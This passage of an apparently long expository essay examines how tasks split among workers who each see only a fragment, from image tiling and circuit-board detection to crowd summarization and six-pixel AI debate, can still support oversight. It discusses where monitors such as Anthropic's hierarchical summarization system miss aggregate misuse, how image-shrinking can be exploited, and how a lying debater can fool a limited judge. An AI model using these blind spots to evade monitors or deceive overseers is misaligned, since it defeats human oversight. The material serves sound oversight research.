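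The researchers then grouped the results into about 14 million candidates and re-examined them. About 6.6 million survived the next stage, and for those they analysed the six months as one coherent piece, which was now feasible because so little of the sky and frequency range was left to search around each candidate. Only four still looked like the simulated signals, and three of those were test signals that researchers had added to the detectors. Other candidates had looked convincing when added up from segments but matched much less well over the entire record, so the whole record was needed to tell them from a real wave, although the segments were good enough for choosing where to look.

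### Knowing that something is there

In 1976 the statistician John Tukey told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Tukey suggested testing the whole collection by comparing the fraction of significant results with the fraction that chance would produce, and named the idea "higher criticism". For n tests at the 5% level, the statistic is

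√n × (fraction significant − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

A value of 2 or more suggests that something is going on. The psychologist's is −0.4.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea by calculating the statistic at many significance levels and taking the largest value. They had in mind cases such as the first days of a biological attack, when symptoms are slightly more common than usual in a few places, but not by enough in any one place to prove an attack.

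In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million records have scores raised by 2.04 standard deviations. More than 20,000 normal records also score above 2.04 by chance, so a typical raised record does not stand out. A worker holding 10,000 records would have about ten raised ones and could not tell which they were.

Counting the scores above 3.5 works much better. A normal dataset would have about 233 by chance, and the raised records bring the total to about 305, nearly five standard deviations higher. With false alarms allowed in 1% of normal datasets, this count detects the anomaly about 98% of the time, compared with 39% for adding up all the scores and 17% for looking only at the highest score. The best threshold is well above 2.04, because normal records become rare faster than raised ones as the score increases.

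The level of 3.5 in the calculation was chosen using the strength of the signal. Higher criticism doesn't need that information because it tries all the levels, though it then needs a somewhat larger excess to count as evidence. Donoho and Jin prove that, for very large datasets and scores that follow the bell curve, it succeeds wherever the best possible test would, even though that test requires knowing how many records are raised and by how much. They also prove that Fisher's method, a standard way of combining evidence from separate tests, fails when the raised records are rarer than about 1 in √n.

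The work splits perfectly among workers. Each one counts how many of their records pass each of a few dozen levels, and someone adds up the counts. The totals show that the dataset contains anomalies, but not which records they are. Of the 305 records above 3.5, about 72 are raised, so an auditor who can check records individually would find about one anomaly in every four opened. The other 928 anomalies are hidden among the normal records.

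Two problems limit the method's practical use. First, Donoho and Jin show that detecting faint signals can require enormous datasets. In one of their examples, with a weaker signal, the expected statistic is 1.64 for a million records and 2.29 for ten billion, while noise alone gives roughly 2.3 and 2.5. Second, the method depends on knowing exactly how normal scores are distributed. If their true spread is 2% larger than assumed, a million normal records will produce about 300 scores above 3.5 instead of about 230, and nearly all of the excess is a calibration error. A worker with 10,000 records would expect three such scores instead of 2.3, a difference too small to notice.

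### Guess from a sample, test on everything

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what to score. Researchers with two large collections of text, such as product reviews from two different years, may not know how the collections differ. Language models can help, but a collection may be far too long for a model to read at once.

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) splits the task of finding differences between two collections of text into guessing and testing. The language model GPT-3 reads a small sample from each collection and suggests a difference, such as "is more positive". A second model then takes pairs of texts from a larger set and judges whether the description fits the text from one collection better than the text from the other. The testing suits separate workers because each judgment involves only two short texts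 and the results only need to be counted.

Comparing two collections also works fairly well when workers make mistakes. Suppose each worker is right 95% of the time about whether a review complains about delivery. If 2% of reviews really do, the workers will report 6.8%, more than three times the true figure. If the true figure rises to 3% the next year, they will report 7.7%. The reported rise is nine tenths of the real one, provided that the workers make the same kinds of mistakes on both collections.

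The guessing is harder because the model can read only a few texts at a time. The follow-up paper, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), limited the model's input to 3,200 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and each text to 256. That leaves room for a dozen long texts or perhaps a few dozen short ones. If a pattern appears in 1% of one collection, a random sample of 25 texts from it misses the pattern 78% of the time and includes it twice or more less than 3% of the time. The researchers therefore first picked out the texts most typical of the difference between the collections. The earlier system also drew many samples, which produces more guesses, and some wrong guesses will pass any test by chance, as in Tukey's story.

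Testing one text at a time also limits which guesses are usable. GPT-3 often suggested statements about an entire collection, such as that it "includes more slang", which can't be judged from a single text. The researchers added a step that rewrites the suggestions so that a worker can check, for example, whether one text contains any slang. Rewriting would not work for "the same complaint appears in hundreds of reviews in almost identical words", because that pattern is relational, like the two matching squares.

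*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) applies the method to pictures. One model writes a caption for each picture, a language model suggests differences based on captions, and CLIP ranks the suggestions by how well they separate the two sets. The researchers warn that the method is "far from guaranteed to uncover all meaningful differences". The language model receives only captions, so it cannot suggest a difference that they leave out, such as a faint stripe left by a damaged lens.

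### Summaries of summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how the AI company Anthropic looks for misuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and one request does not show which. The usual safeguard is a classifier that scores each interaction for harm, but Sumers and colleagues point out that reducing an interaction to one number makes it hard to spot behaviour that is harmful only in aggregate.

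Their system, published in February 2025, passes text summaries up instead. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries, typically all from the same user, then fit into one input, and the model writes a report on the overall pattern that cites particular interactions. People review the reports that look most serious. The model also has instructions to flag harms missing from its list of examples, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way.

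The workers' reports resemble reports on what crosses the border of a fragment, except that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Someone reading a thousand summaries that read only "clicked a button on a website" can see the repetition but not that all the buttons were advertisements. Grouping the data by user has the same limitation as grouping payments by card owner, because a click farm spread over 500 accounts may look harmless in every report. Anthropic has a separate system, Clio, that looks for patterns across many users.

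Anthropic staff judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues say the reports on overall usage are harder to assess. Reviewers read the report first and opened the original interactions only if they agreed it pointed to possible misuse. This procedure reveals false alarms, but if a report had missed a click farm, a reviewer would have had no reason to open the interactions behind it. The researchers call the reports highly reliable but give no figure for missed patterns.

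Later tests have used questions with known answers, so misses can be detected. *Oolong* (Bertsch and Pratapa, 2025) tested whether models can judge many short pieces of text and combine the results, for example to find the most common category. The leading models of the time struggled even with inputs of moderate length. Giving each piece to a separate worker and counting the results with a program should avoid part of this difficulty, since each worker reads only one piece and the program counts accurately. *CorpusQA* (2026) uses collections of up to 10 million tokens and questions whose evidence is scattered across them, so a system that fetches only the few most relevant documents will miss much of the evidence.

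*LOCA-bench* (2026) examined models that work through a task by calling tools. As the material accumulated, they tended to stop early and treat part of the evidence as all of it. One model had to find products in a catalogue that met certain requirements. It checked 100 items, found none that qualified, and concluded that the catalogue had none, although it contained more items. Models also sometimes found the right value and later copied it incorrectly.

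A model that reads a large share can make the same mistake, but a program one level up can check the reports received against the list of shares and flag any share with no report. It can detect that a worker stopped halfway through a share only if the report includes the number of records the worker read, and it has to trust that count.

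## Do an overview, overlapping pieces and a choice of where to look help?

A program can notice that a worker sent no report, but not that every report missed a pattern because it spanned several workers' pieces. Designers therefore try to restore some of the whole view. They can give one worker a small copy of the entire input, let the pieces overlap, pass summaries up to someone who combines them, or choose the next piece based on the last answer. Researchers have tried all of these, on photographs, circuit boards, nerve tissue and a detective story.

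### A small copy of the whole picture

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have an encoder that turns a picture into tokens. Many encoders accept pictures of only one small size. *Beyond LLaVA-HD* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual workaround. The software cuts a large photograph into square tiles, 336 pixels a side, and encodes each one separately. It also shrinks the entire photograph to an overview of the same size and encodes that. The language model reads the tokens from all these pictures before it answers. If the software cuts a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into nine tiles, the overview supplies only a tenth of the tokens.

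The encoder, like a worker, sees only a fragment, but the language model receives a detailed report on every tile and can compare any two of them. Its task is therefore much more like fitting border reports together than counting votes.

In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning*, Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish (2025) trained five versions of one small model to measure what the overview adds. The scores are percentages, except in the last column, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

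| What the model received | School science (ScienceQA) | Relations in a scene (GQA) | Text in photographs (TextVQA) | Mixed skills (MM-Vet) | Open-ended answers (LLaVA-Bench) | Is this object present? (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview only | 71.3 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 28.3 | 58.4 | 78.6 |
| 4 tiles | 73.5 | 50.8 | 39.8 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 81.9 |
| 4 tiles and overview | 78.2 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 27.1 | 30.6 | 81.5 |
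| 9 tiles | 66.1 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| 9 tiles and overview | 80.2 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 77.0 |

Nine sharp tiles did worse than one blurred overview on all six tests. Adding the overview to the tiles raised the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the gain was larger with nine tiles than with four. But tiles with an overview clearly beat the overview alone only on the science questions. They lost on text in photographs, where sharp detail ought to help most. Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues suspect that joining the tokens end to end is a poor way to combine text scattered over several tiles.

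Some of these failures probably have little to do with missing information. The answer to half the POPE questions is yes, so a model that always said yes would score 67, twice the score of the model with nine tiles. Each row also comes from a separately trained model, so small differences between rows could be luck.

The overview also helped in a larger system. According to *InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD* (2024), removing it lowered every score, including one test of general ability by 4.4%. When pictures were large and varied in size, the model also benefited from a special token that marks the end of each row of the picture but carries no information about what the picture shows.

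The overview added only 10% to 12% to the energy that Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues used in the main phase of training. But it also shows somebody a version of the whole picture, which is a problem for an overseer worried about manipulation. Even a copy of 32 by 32 pixels in 4-bit grey has about 10¹²³³ possible forms, far more than Christiano would accept.

### When less detail helps

An overview can also show things that sharp tiles hide. For *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) generated 112 pictures of ordinary scenes, such as a street at sunset, in which the light and dark areas also form a word or a silhouette. A person can see it by standing back or squinting.

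Li and colleagues asked 11 models of the time, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether anything was hidden in each picture. No model found more than 5.4% of the words or of the objects. Telling the models the answer and asking them to confirm it raised the best score only to 10.7%. The researchers then shrank each picture to between 32 and 128 pixels and asked again. Scores for the 11 models now ran from 91% to 100%. (The paper's abstract claims more than 99%, which only some of the models reached.)

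At full size, one stroke of a letter may be hundreds of pixels long, and any small patch of it shows just brickwork or sky. The word is a relational pattern because it exists only in how distant bright and dark areas relate. Shrinking the picture brings those areas next to each other. Workers looking at full-size tiles would presumably miss the word, however many workers there were, unless they reported each tile's brightness and someone mapped the reports, which would amount to making an overview.

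The experiment has gaps. Li and colleagues chose the range of 32 to 128 pixels after trying five models on a single picture. They included no pictures without hidden content, so they couldn't measure how often a model would find a word that isn't there. Changing the brightness or contrast instead of the size almost always failed, but they report this for only one picture.

Relying on an overview for safety is a problem because a picture can show one thing to the worker with the small copy and something else to everyone with a sharp tile. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) cites a demonstration that attackers can exploit the shrinking step in commercial systems.

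### Pieces that overlap

An overview does little for an object that a cut runs through. *Qwen-Image-HD* (2026) describes a program that draws large pictures tile by tile. Without a small copy of the picture so far, the program repeated the same content in different regions, even though it still had sharp views of the neighbouring tiles. When it had the small copy but not the neighbouring tiles, the layout held but seams appeared along the tile edges.

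Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2026), in *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects*, measured how much recognition suffers at the edges when images are cut into pieces. They trained a detector to find faults such as broken or missing copper in photographs of circuit boards, using squares 640 pixels wide. The squares either sat edge to edge or overlapped by 128 pixels. With the overlap, any fault narrower than 128 pixels appears whole in at least one square. The table gives the share of faults found in two collections of boards.

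| Distance from the fault's centre to a tile edge | First set, no overlap | First set, overlap | Second set, no overlap | Second set, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 pixels | 26% | 70% | 63% | 100% |
| 16 to 32 pixels | 54% | 54% | 94% | 97% |
| More than 32 pixels | 83% | 82% | 99% | 97% |

Overlap made a large difference for faults beside an edge and almost none for the others. The top row covers few faults, probably 23 in the first set and 35 in the second judging by the percentages, so 100% would mean 35 out of 35.

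With overlapping tiles, processing took 35% longer in the first set and 26% longer in the second. The same overlap would need 56% more tiles for very large pictures and nearly twice as many for a block of tissue cut into cubes. The overlap also caused slightly more false alarms, since more tiles give the detector more chances to make a mistake.

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues also tried combining detections from neighbouring tiles. When the detector found part of a fault at the edge of one tile and part of the same kind of fault just across the border, the program raised its confidence in both. This found no more border faults than overlap alone did, because two partial detections add little once one worker has seen the whole fault.

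In the same study, a detector trained on shrunken pictures of entire boards scored 0.70 on such pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.01 on sharp tiles. The faults in the tiles were far larger than any it had seen. People who move from whole scans to magnified pieces of them might also lose some skill, though surely not this much.

### Things longer than any overlap

Overlap works for a fault 80 pixels wide, but a road or a nerve fibre runs through many pieces, so the workers need to agree on which part in one piece continues which part in the next. This is the border-merging repair that worked for the connected figure. In practice it can produce a split, where nobody joins two parts of the same thing, or a merge, where somebody joins parts of two different things.

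Joining pieces across borders can set off a chain of merges. *Remote SAMsing* (2026) describes software that outlines every object in pictures taken from above, one tile at a time. When the software joined all outlines that touched across a border, 83% of one test area became a single object, because a building that touched a tree on one side and a road on the other was merged with both. Two changes helped. The software now processes a small area beyond the edge of each tile, so that outlines reach the border instead of stopping short of it. It also joins each outline only to the one it shares the most border with. A road that forks exactly at the border would presumably lose a branch, but that is a much smaller mistake than merging a whole neighbourhood into one object.

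*Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (Kim, Greene and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs nerve cells from electron microscope images with help from players of EyeWire, an online game that relies on handovers of this kind. A player sees a small cube of tissue with part of one branch already coloured in, and adds the pieces that continue it until the branch reaches the sides of the cube. Neighbouring cubes overlap, so the end of the branch in one cube appears as the coloured start in the next. Several players trace each cube, and the game combines their choices.

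A player who stops where the branch gets thin causes a split, and everything beyond that point is missing. A player who crosses into a neighbouring cell causes a merge, and the players in the following cubes then accurately trace the wrong cell because they have only the coloured start to go on. Small errors compound, as they do in any merging of border reports. If the combined tracing of each cube is right 99% of the time, a branch that passes through 50 cubes is traced entirely correctly only about 61% of the time.

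Voting inside a cube can't catch a merge from an earlier cube, but someone who looks at the finished cell often can, for instance because it has two cell bodies. The game's players had that kind of oversight when four of the paper's authors supervised their reconstruction of the cells for *Special nuclear layer contacts between starburst amacrine cells in the mouse retina*. In the later project *Eyewire II*, software does the tracing and people proofread the joins. The project has so far produced more than 25,000 cells from nearly a square millimetre of mouse retina.

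### Summaries that go up and come back down

With a branch, a worker at least knows what to pass on, but a worker with one page of a detective story doesn't know which details will matter.

In *Hard Feelings*, a short story by Barbara D'Amato, two police officers are accused of leaving a man to die in a fire. One says he was cold when she touched him and therefore already dead. The other says he was still warm. They disagree because she had just been feeling her way along a hot wall, while her partner had been patting snow onto another man's burns. The paragraph about the snow reads like ordinary action, and it solves the case only when the reader combines it with the wall and the two statements.

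Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, used this story and a 104-minute film to test whether people who each see a small part can judge what is important in the whole. They cut the story into 29 pieces and the film into 30. Four Mechanical Turk workers do each job. In the upward phase, a worker reads four consecutive pieces, writes a summary and picks the most representative piece. At the next level, workers read the summaries from three such groups, vote for the best version of each, and summarize the winning versions. This continues until one summary covers the whole story.

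The work then goes back down the tree. Each worker sees the top summary and every summary between it and their own part of the tree. They describe the most important event in each branch below and rate its importance from 1 to 7. A program scales the ratings so that no part scores higher than the branch it belongs to. If a branch has a score of 0.5 and a worker rates its three parts 3, 3 and 6, the parts get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

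Verroios and Bernstein compared the results with the rankings of four experienced freelancers who had read or watched everything. For lists of up to eight film scenes, the tree agreed with the freelancers on the most important scenes three to four times as often as workers who rated four scenes without any context. For the story, it agreed about 50% more often. For longer lists, the tree did almost as well as Mechanical Turk workers who had seen everything. With a list of six, the difference between the tree and these workers was statistically significant for the story but not for the film.

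Verroios and Bernstein also tried a partial version of the method, in which workers got the top summary and then rated single pieces. This worked almost as well as the full tree for the story, since a short summary could mention nearly every important event, but it was clearly worse for the film.

The tree of summaries was the most expensive method, at $210 for the film and $70 for the story. Paying four people to watch or read everything cost $80 and $40, and rating pieces without context cost $60 and $22. So the tree makes sense only when the input is too long for anyone to take in, or when no one should see all of it. The experiment used inputs that one person could finish in an evening so that the tree could be compared with people who had seen or read everything. Verroios and Bernstein built each tree only once.

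They also gave the crowd a puzzle that no one could take in at a glance, a grid of 680 by 680 words. Marking sequences such as "horse, dog, cat, giraffe" revealed letters and digits, and marking sequences among those revealed a picture of a tennis player. After the upward phase, most of the racket and torso were missing, because workers had overlooked sequences or the cuts had split them. In the downward phase, workers saw the rough picture and judged how important each element was to it, which made the racket and torso much clearer.

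Passing the answer back down makes the method work, but it could also mislead workers. A worker who knows that the picture should show a tennis player will find a racket more easily, even when there isn't one, just as viewers see a rabbit in the drawing once they have decided it shows one. Li and North, who had 325 crowd workers solve a fictional terrorist plot in stages, studied how errors pass from one stage to the next. They write that most such systems still need experts to step in.

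### Choosing where to look

Tiles cover the whole image, so most of the processing goes into pieces that don't matter. The alternative is to look at the whole image roughly and then pick which parts to examine closely. In *Guided Visual Search as a Core Mechanism in Multimodal LLMs*, Wu and Xie (2023) built a system in which a language model guides a search through a large picture, using an algorithm called V*. They also published a set of questions about small objects. Later systems extended the idea, including ZoomEye, which explores a tree of zoomed views, and DeepEyes, which learns by trial and reward to crop the regions it needs while it reasons.

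Vohra and Xu tested how much a second look helps current models, using 601 questions about small details in large photographs. They sent each photograph as it was, as an overview with four or nine overlapping tiles, or in two steps. In the two-step version, the model first selected a region to examine, then received that region at full resolution along with the overview. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

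| Model | One look at the photograph | Overview and up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

The zoom did about as well as the tiles while using roughly 40% as many image tokens. OpenAI's two models scored low in the first column mostly because OpenAI's service rejected 215 of the photographs as too large. Sol scored 79.0% on the rest.

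Part of the gain comes from restoring detail that is lost when the services shrink large photographs before the model sees them. But Claude received the photograph at full size for about half the questions, and on those, tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think this is because a small object fills more of a tile than of a photograph. For small details, looking at pieces seems to work better than looking once at the whole photograph, provided that the model also gets the overview.

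The choice of region can also go wrong. Wu and Xie's questions come with the location of each object, so *InCue* (2026) could check how often a chosen crop contained the object. With a half-image window, the best method included the object 83.2% of the time and three others between 68% and 78%. In *HERO* (2025), adding the most relevant tile to an overview raised the score on text in photographs from 54.1 to 57.1, while adding the fourth most relevant tile instead lowered it to 53.0. *HERO* used software to rank the tiles, but a person who chose badly might lower the score too.

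Cropping also helps with only some questions. *C$^2$-Routing* (2026) reports that cropping raised scores by 4.6 points on questions about local detail, but lowered them by 3.1 on questions about the overall scene and by 7.4 on text and documents. *Visual Funnel* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by adding crops at several widths, so that the model sees a word, the lines around it and the wider page. Adding crops helped up to three, and a fourth slightly lowered accuracy.

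Letting workers ask for another look also depends on whether they can tell when they haven't seen enough. Vohra and Xu examined questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with one look, probably because the single look lost the detail. On these questions, Claude replied that it couldn't tell or gave low confidence more than 90% of the time. Gemini did so only 52% to 57% of the time, and otherwise gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Using tiles only after an unsure reply from Claude came within 1.4 points of the accuracy of always using them, with 62% to 70% of the tokens. With Gemini, the same rule would save few tokens without losing accuracy.

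### Looking again instead of remembering

People look repeatedly to avoid having to remember. The Santa Fe Institute describes experiments by Marina Dubova and Arseny Moskvichev in which people had to say whether two blurred images were identical while seeing only one section at a time. They kept switching back and forth, more often when the images were hard to tell apart. When the experimenters prevented switching, people were slower and less accurate. Many began to name details out loud, which kept them accurate only when the details were easy to put into words.

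Workers who never see each other's fragments are always in that harder condition. They can compare two squares using the word "black", but no word works as well for the texture of breast tissue or a particular curve of a jaw.

One remedy is to show a single worker the two small pieces side by side. That worker needs no memory and sees very little, but somebody has to know which two pieces to compare. There are 630 possible pairs among 36 squares and 11,781 among 154 tiles. The two-step zoom avoids the need for memory by sending the overview again with the crop. A new worker could therefore take the second step, but then one more person would have seen a version of the whole.

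### Dividing one photograph

Suppose a drone takes an 8,000 by 6,000 pixel photograph of a car park, and the question is whether any vehicle is standing in the fire lane. The lane is a strip of tarmac 100 pixels wide that runs across the site between rows of parked cars and is marked only at its two ends. A car is 20 pixels wide and 50 long. A worker whose piece comes from the middle of the lane sees a car on tarmac and can't tell whether it is allowed there.

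Three workers first look at a copy shrunk to 500 by 375 pixels. At that size a car is about one pixel wide and invisible, but the lane is six pixels wide, and each worker draws a line along it. To check the line, the program cuts two sharp crops around its ends and asks three other workers whether the markings are there. If they are not, the first group has marked the wrong strip.

The program then cuts the photograph into tiles of 640 pixels that overlap by 64, enough to show any car whole in at least one tile. This takes 154 tiles instead of 130. Three workers look at each tile the line passes through, perhaps 20 in all, and report the position of every vehicle. A lorry 150 pixels long may not fit inside the overlap, so workers also report where any vehicle crosses the edge of their tile, and the program joins each part to the one part from another tile that fits it best. When a worker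 can't tell whether a shape is a car or a shadow, three more workers get an enlarged crop of it. The program removes duplicates and checks whether any vehicle lies on the line.

With five doubtful shapes, this method takes 84 judgments. Reading all 154 tiles three times would take 462, and the program would still have to assume that the lane runs straight between its two ends. The lower count depends on three workers seeing the small copy, so an overseer who can't trust each of them with 187,500 pixels has to have every tile read instead.

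### Tests that could show it failing

A whole-view test compares the scheme with people who can see the whole photograph and zoom in anywhere. The photographs need known answers, preferably from someone who walked round the site, and about half should have an empty lane. If people with the whole view are right 90% of the time and those using the scheme 80%, about 200 photographs in each condition would give a good chance of detecting the difference. Workers with only the small copy should take the same test. If they do as well as those using the full scheme, the tiles aren't improving accuracy.

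A shuffled test checks whether the scheme uses the layout. The tile workers see the same tiles as before, but the program receives false positions for them. In earlier experiments with shuffled pictures, people and networks also saw the seams between the pieces, which made a drop in accuracy hard to interpret. This test avoids that problem because no worker sees a seam. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, because the vehicles are now in random places relative to the lane. If it doesn't, the scheme is relying on something else, such as a tendency to answer yes whenever a car park looks crowded. For a task where the evidence is supposed to be additive, accuracy should stay the same, and a drop would mean that the layout matters.

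In a border test, the experimenter shifts the whole grid by 288 pixels, half the distance between tiles, and runs the scheme again. Vehicles that were at an edge are now near the middle of a tile, and the list of vehicles should stay the same. The experimenter can also paste cars and lorries into the photograph, some across edges and some well inside tiles, and compare how many of each group the workers find. On the first set of circuit boards, without overlap, the workers found 26% of the items across edges and 83% of those well inside. If the cars pass the test and the lorries don't, the fault is in the joining step.

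## Can a judge who sees a few pixels check a claim about a whole image?

Workers in the fire-lane scheme have to search the whole strip because nobody can tell them where a vehicle might be. If someone who had seen the whole photograph pointed to a lorry in the lane, a single crop would be enough to check the claim. Debate relies on this kind of checking. In 2018, Irving and colleagues used an extreme version in which the judge saw only four or six pixels of each picture.

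### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in the same 28 by 28 format as the digit network described earlier. They trained the judge, a convolutional network, in advance on labelled digits. For each digit it received the positions and brightness of six pixels, chosen at random from those the pen had touched. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time. A second judge, trained on four pixels, reached 48.2%. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

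The researchers then stopped training the judge and had two players compete in front of it. Both players see the whole digit, but one has to tell the truth and the other has to lie. Each names a label, and then they take turns revealing one pixel that the pen touched until the judge has six. They choose which pixels to show but cannot alter them. The judge scores all ten digits, and the player whose label scores higher wins, even if some third digit scores higher than both.

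Irving and colleagues give an example in which the digit is a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 5 and a 6 share. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, which is blank in most 6s, and the judge picks 5.

The players had no training. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search tried 10,000 continuations of the game, got the judge's verdict at the end of each, and chose the move it had explored most. The results therefore show what happens when both sides play nearly perfectly and can consult the judge as often as they like, but not whether a trained debater would find the same moves.

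Precommitment means naming a label first and sticking to it. The researchers also ran the game without it, so that the liar won if the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong. The table gives the share of test digits on which the honest player won, averaged over who moved first.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
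| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Unless the liar has to commit to a digit in advance, they can start by making a 3 look like an 8 and switch to 9 if the honest player's pixels rule out the 8.

### What the 88.9% measures

The comparison between 59.4% and 88.9% is fairer than it looks. The judge in the debate picks between two labels instead of ten, so a coin toss would be right half the time. But the researchers played nine games for each digit, one for every wrong label, and counted the digit as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. If every game were an independent coin toss, the honest player would win all nine for only one digit in 512. Without a debate, the judge also has to rank the true digit above nine others to be right.

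The comparison is still not quite like for like. The judge alone has to reject all nine wrong labels using the same six pixels. With precommitment, the honest player gets a new set of six for each wrong label, and can choose different pixels to refute "8" than to refute "1". Without precommitment, the result depends on a single set of six, as it does for the judge alone. The rise from 59.4% to 74.4% is therefore the best measure of what the players' choice of pixels adds. The further rise to 88.9% comes from making the liar commit to one wrong label in advance.

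Taking the best of the nine lies also understates how hard it is to lie with a random label. The honest player wins 98.8% of all the games if only one lie works on each of the lost digits, and 88.9% if all nine work.

The 88.9% is the share of digits on which a player who already knew the right label could beat every lie by telling the truth, so it is not the accuracy of a system that classifies new digits. On those digits, a player who only wants to win should tell the truth. On the other 11.1%, at least one lie beats the truth, and the same player might well choose that lie. An ordinary network that sees the whole digit is right about 99% of the time, so even with near-perfect players, limiting the judge to six pixels lowers accuracy by about ten points.

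The six pixels also carry information through their positions, which the judge learns. There are about 3 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose six positions out of 784, and including the brightness of each pixel brings the number of possible inputs to nearly 10²⁹. This is close to the unsafe end of Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰. Even four positions can be chosen in more than 10¹⁰ ways.

### Why the liar prefers an 8

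The judge's mistakes on random pixels followed no obvious pattern, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players may reveal only pixels the pen touched. Most of the strokes of a 5 fit inside an 8, so nearly everything the honest player can show also fits an 8. A blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke would expose the lie, but the rules forbid showing it. Letting the players reveal blank pixels would test this explanation.

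Vojtěch Kovařík and four collaborators repeated the experiment in 2019 and got similar results, though they tested the strongest players on 100 digits instead of the original 10,000. The honest player did somewhat worse on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. A picture of a coat has far more nonzero pixels than a digit, so the search program had roughly ten times as many moves to consider at each turn.

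The same group trained a digit classifier on the verdicts of debates. The classifier guessed a label, and a player defended it against an opponent who did not have to commit to a label in advance. The classifier learned from the guess only if the defender won. It was clearly more accurate than the debates, probably because some of the debates' errors cancelled out in training, as independent mistakes do in a vote.

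The classifier never saw the true labels, but the judge had learned from labelled digits. The debaters were also weak because they tried only 100 continuations per move, and Kovařík noted that results at this strength are close to those of players who reveal pixels at random. The experiment shows that the training procedure runs stably, but gives little evidence of how much good debating adds.

### One pixel of a cat

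Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, while the judge sees a blank screen. One debater has to lie. Both debaters can say anything and draw rectangles on the judge's screen, and each can reveal one pixel per game.

Suppose the picture shows a cat, and Alice says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob claims the picture shows a dog, so he cannot admit it is a cat's eye and says it is a blade of the grass the dog is playing in. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the thin rectangle. Bob now has to invent an explanation for that too. The argument narrows until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it and wins.

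Even if each debater can reveal only one pixel, the judge can accept hundreds of statements about the picture without checking any of them. If Alice claims that some spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win at once, so when he doesn't, he is admitting that she is right. The limits on the game are how long the debate can last and how much of it the judge can follow.

The team played informally and published no statistics. They say the honest player tends to win. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, because it is hard to make up a detailed lie quickly. That suggests some of the honest player's advantage came from the liar's slowness. A program could first draw a complete picture of a dog that matches the cat wherever possible, then describe it as quickly as an honest player describes the photograph.

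Players have also found disputes that no pixel can settle. In an image of a black cat, both sides may agree that a spot is dark but disagree about whether it is the nose or chest fur. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but a single bright pixel might be a whisker or light reflected off the fur. The liar can also call a light grey pixel medium grey, and a judge who sees it without its surroundings cannot tell who is right. Requiring exact brightness values would prevent this, but a liar can still agree on every value and dispute what the pixels show together.

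Revealing a pixel also protects the judge only from lies about the picture. In one game, the honest player argued that the animal had a tortoiseshell coat, which dogs never have. A judge who doesn't know much about coats has to trust that rule about dogs, and a liar could state a made-up one just as confidently.

### Following the tree in reverse

Christiano got the idea of working up from single pixels to an animal from three rounds of a similar game. A debater might say that the animal is a cat because it has pointed ears, and then that the left ear is separated from the background by two lines meeting at about 60 degrees. Each claim rests on simpler ones, down to single pixels. Christiano thought that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same tree of claims in reverse. He thought this "pretty strongly suggests" that amplification will be able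 to classify images.

The first problem is finding the tree of claims. Suppose each claim rests on ten simpler ones, and it takes five levels to get from "cat" down to pixels. A debate follows one path through the tree and checks five claims. Checking the whole tree takes about 100,000 checks, which is feasible for a machine. But those 100,000 claims are the right ones only because the debater had seen the cat and knew where its ear was. A system that starts from the pixels has to find the ear, and in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels there are about 1.7 × 10¹¹ ways to choose three points that might form a corner.

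Starting with short edges and joining them into larger shapes removes most of these candidates, because the system only has to join edges that exist. The early reading machines worked in much this way. In a photograph, though, the system would find many corners of about 60 degrees in leaves, roofs and folded cloth, and would still have to decide which of them are ears.

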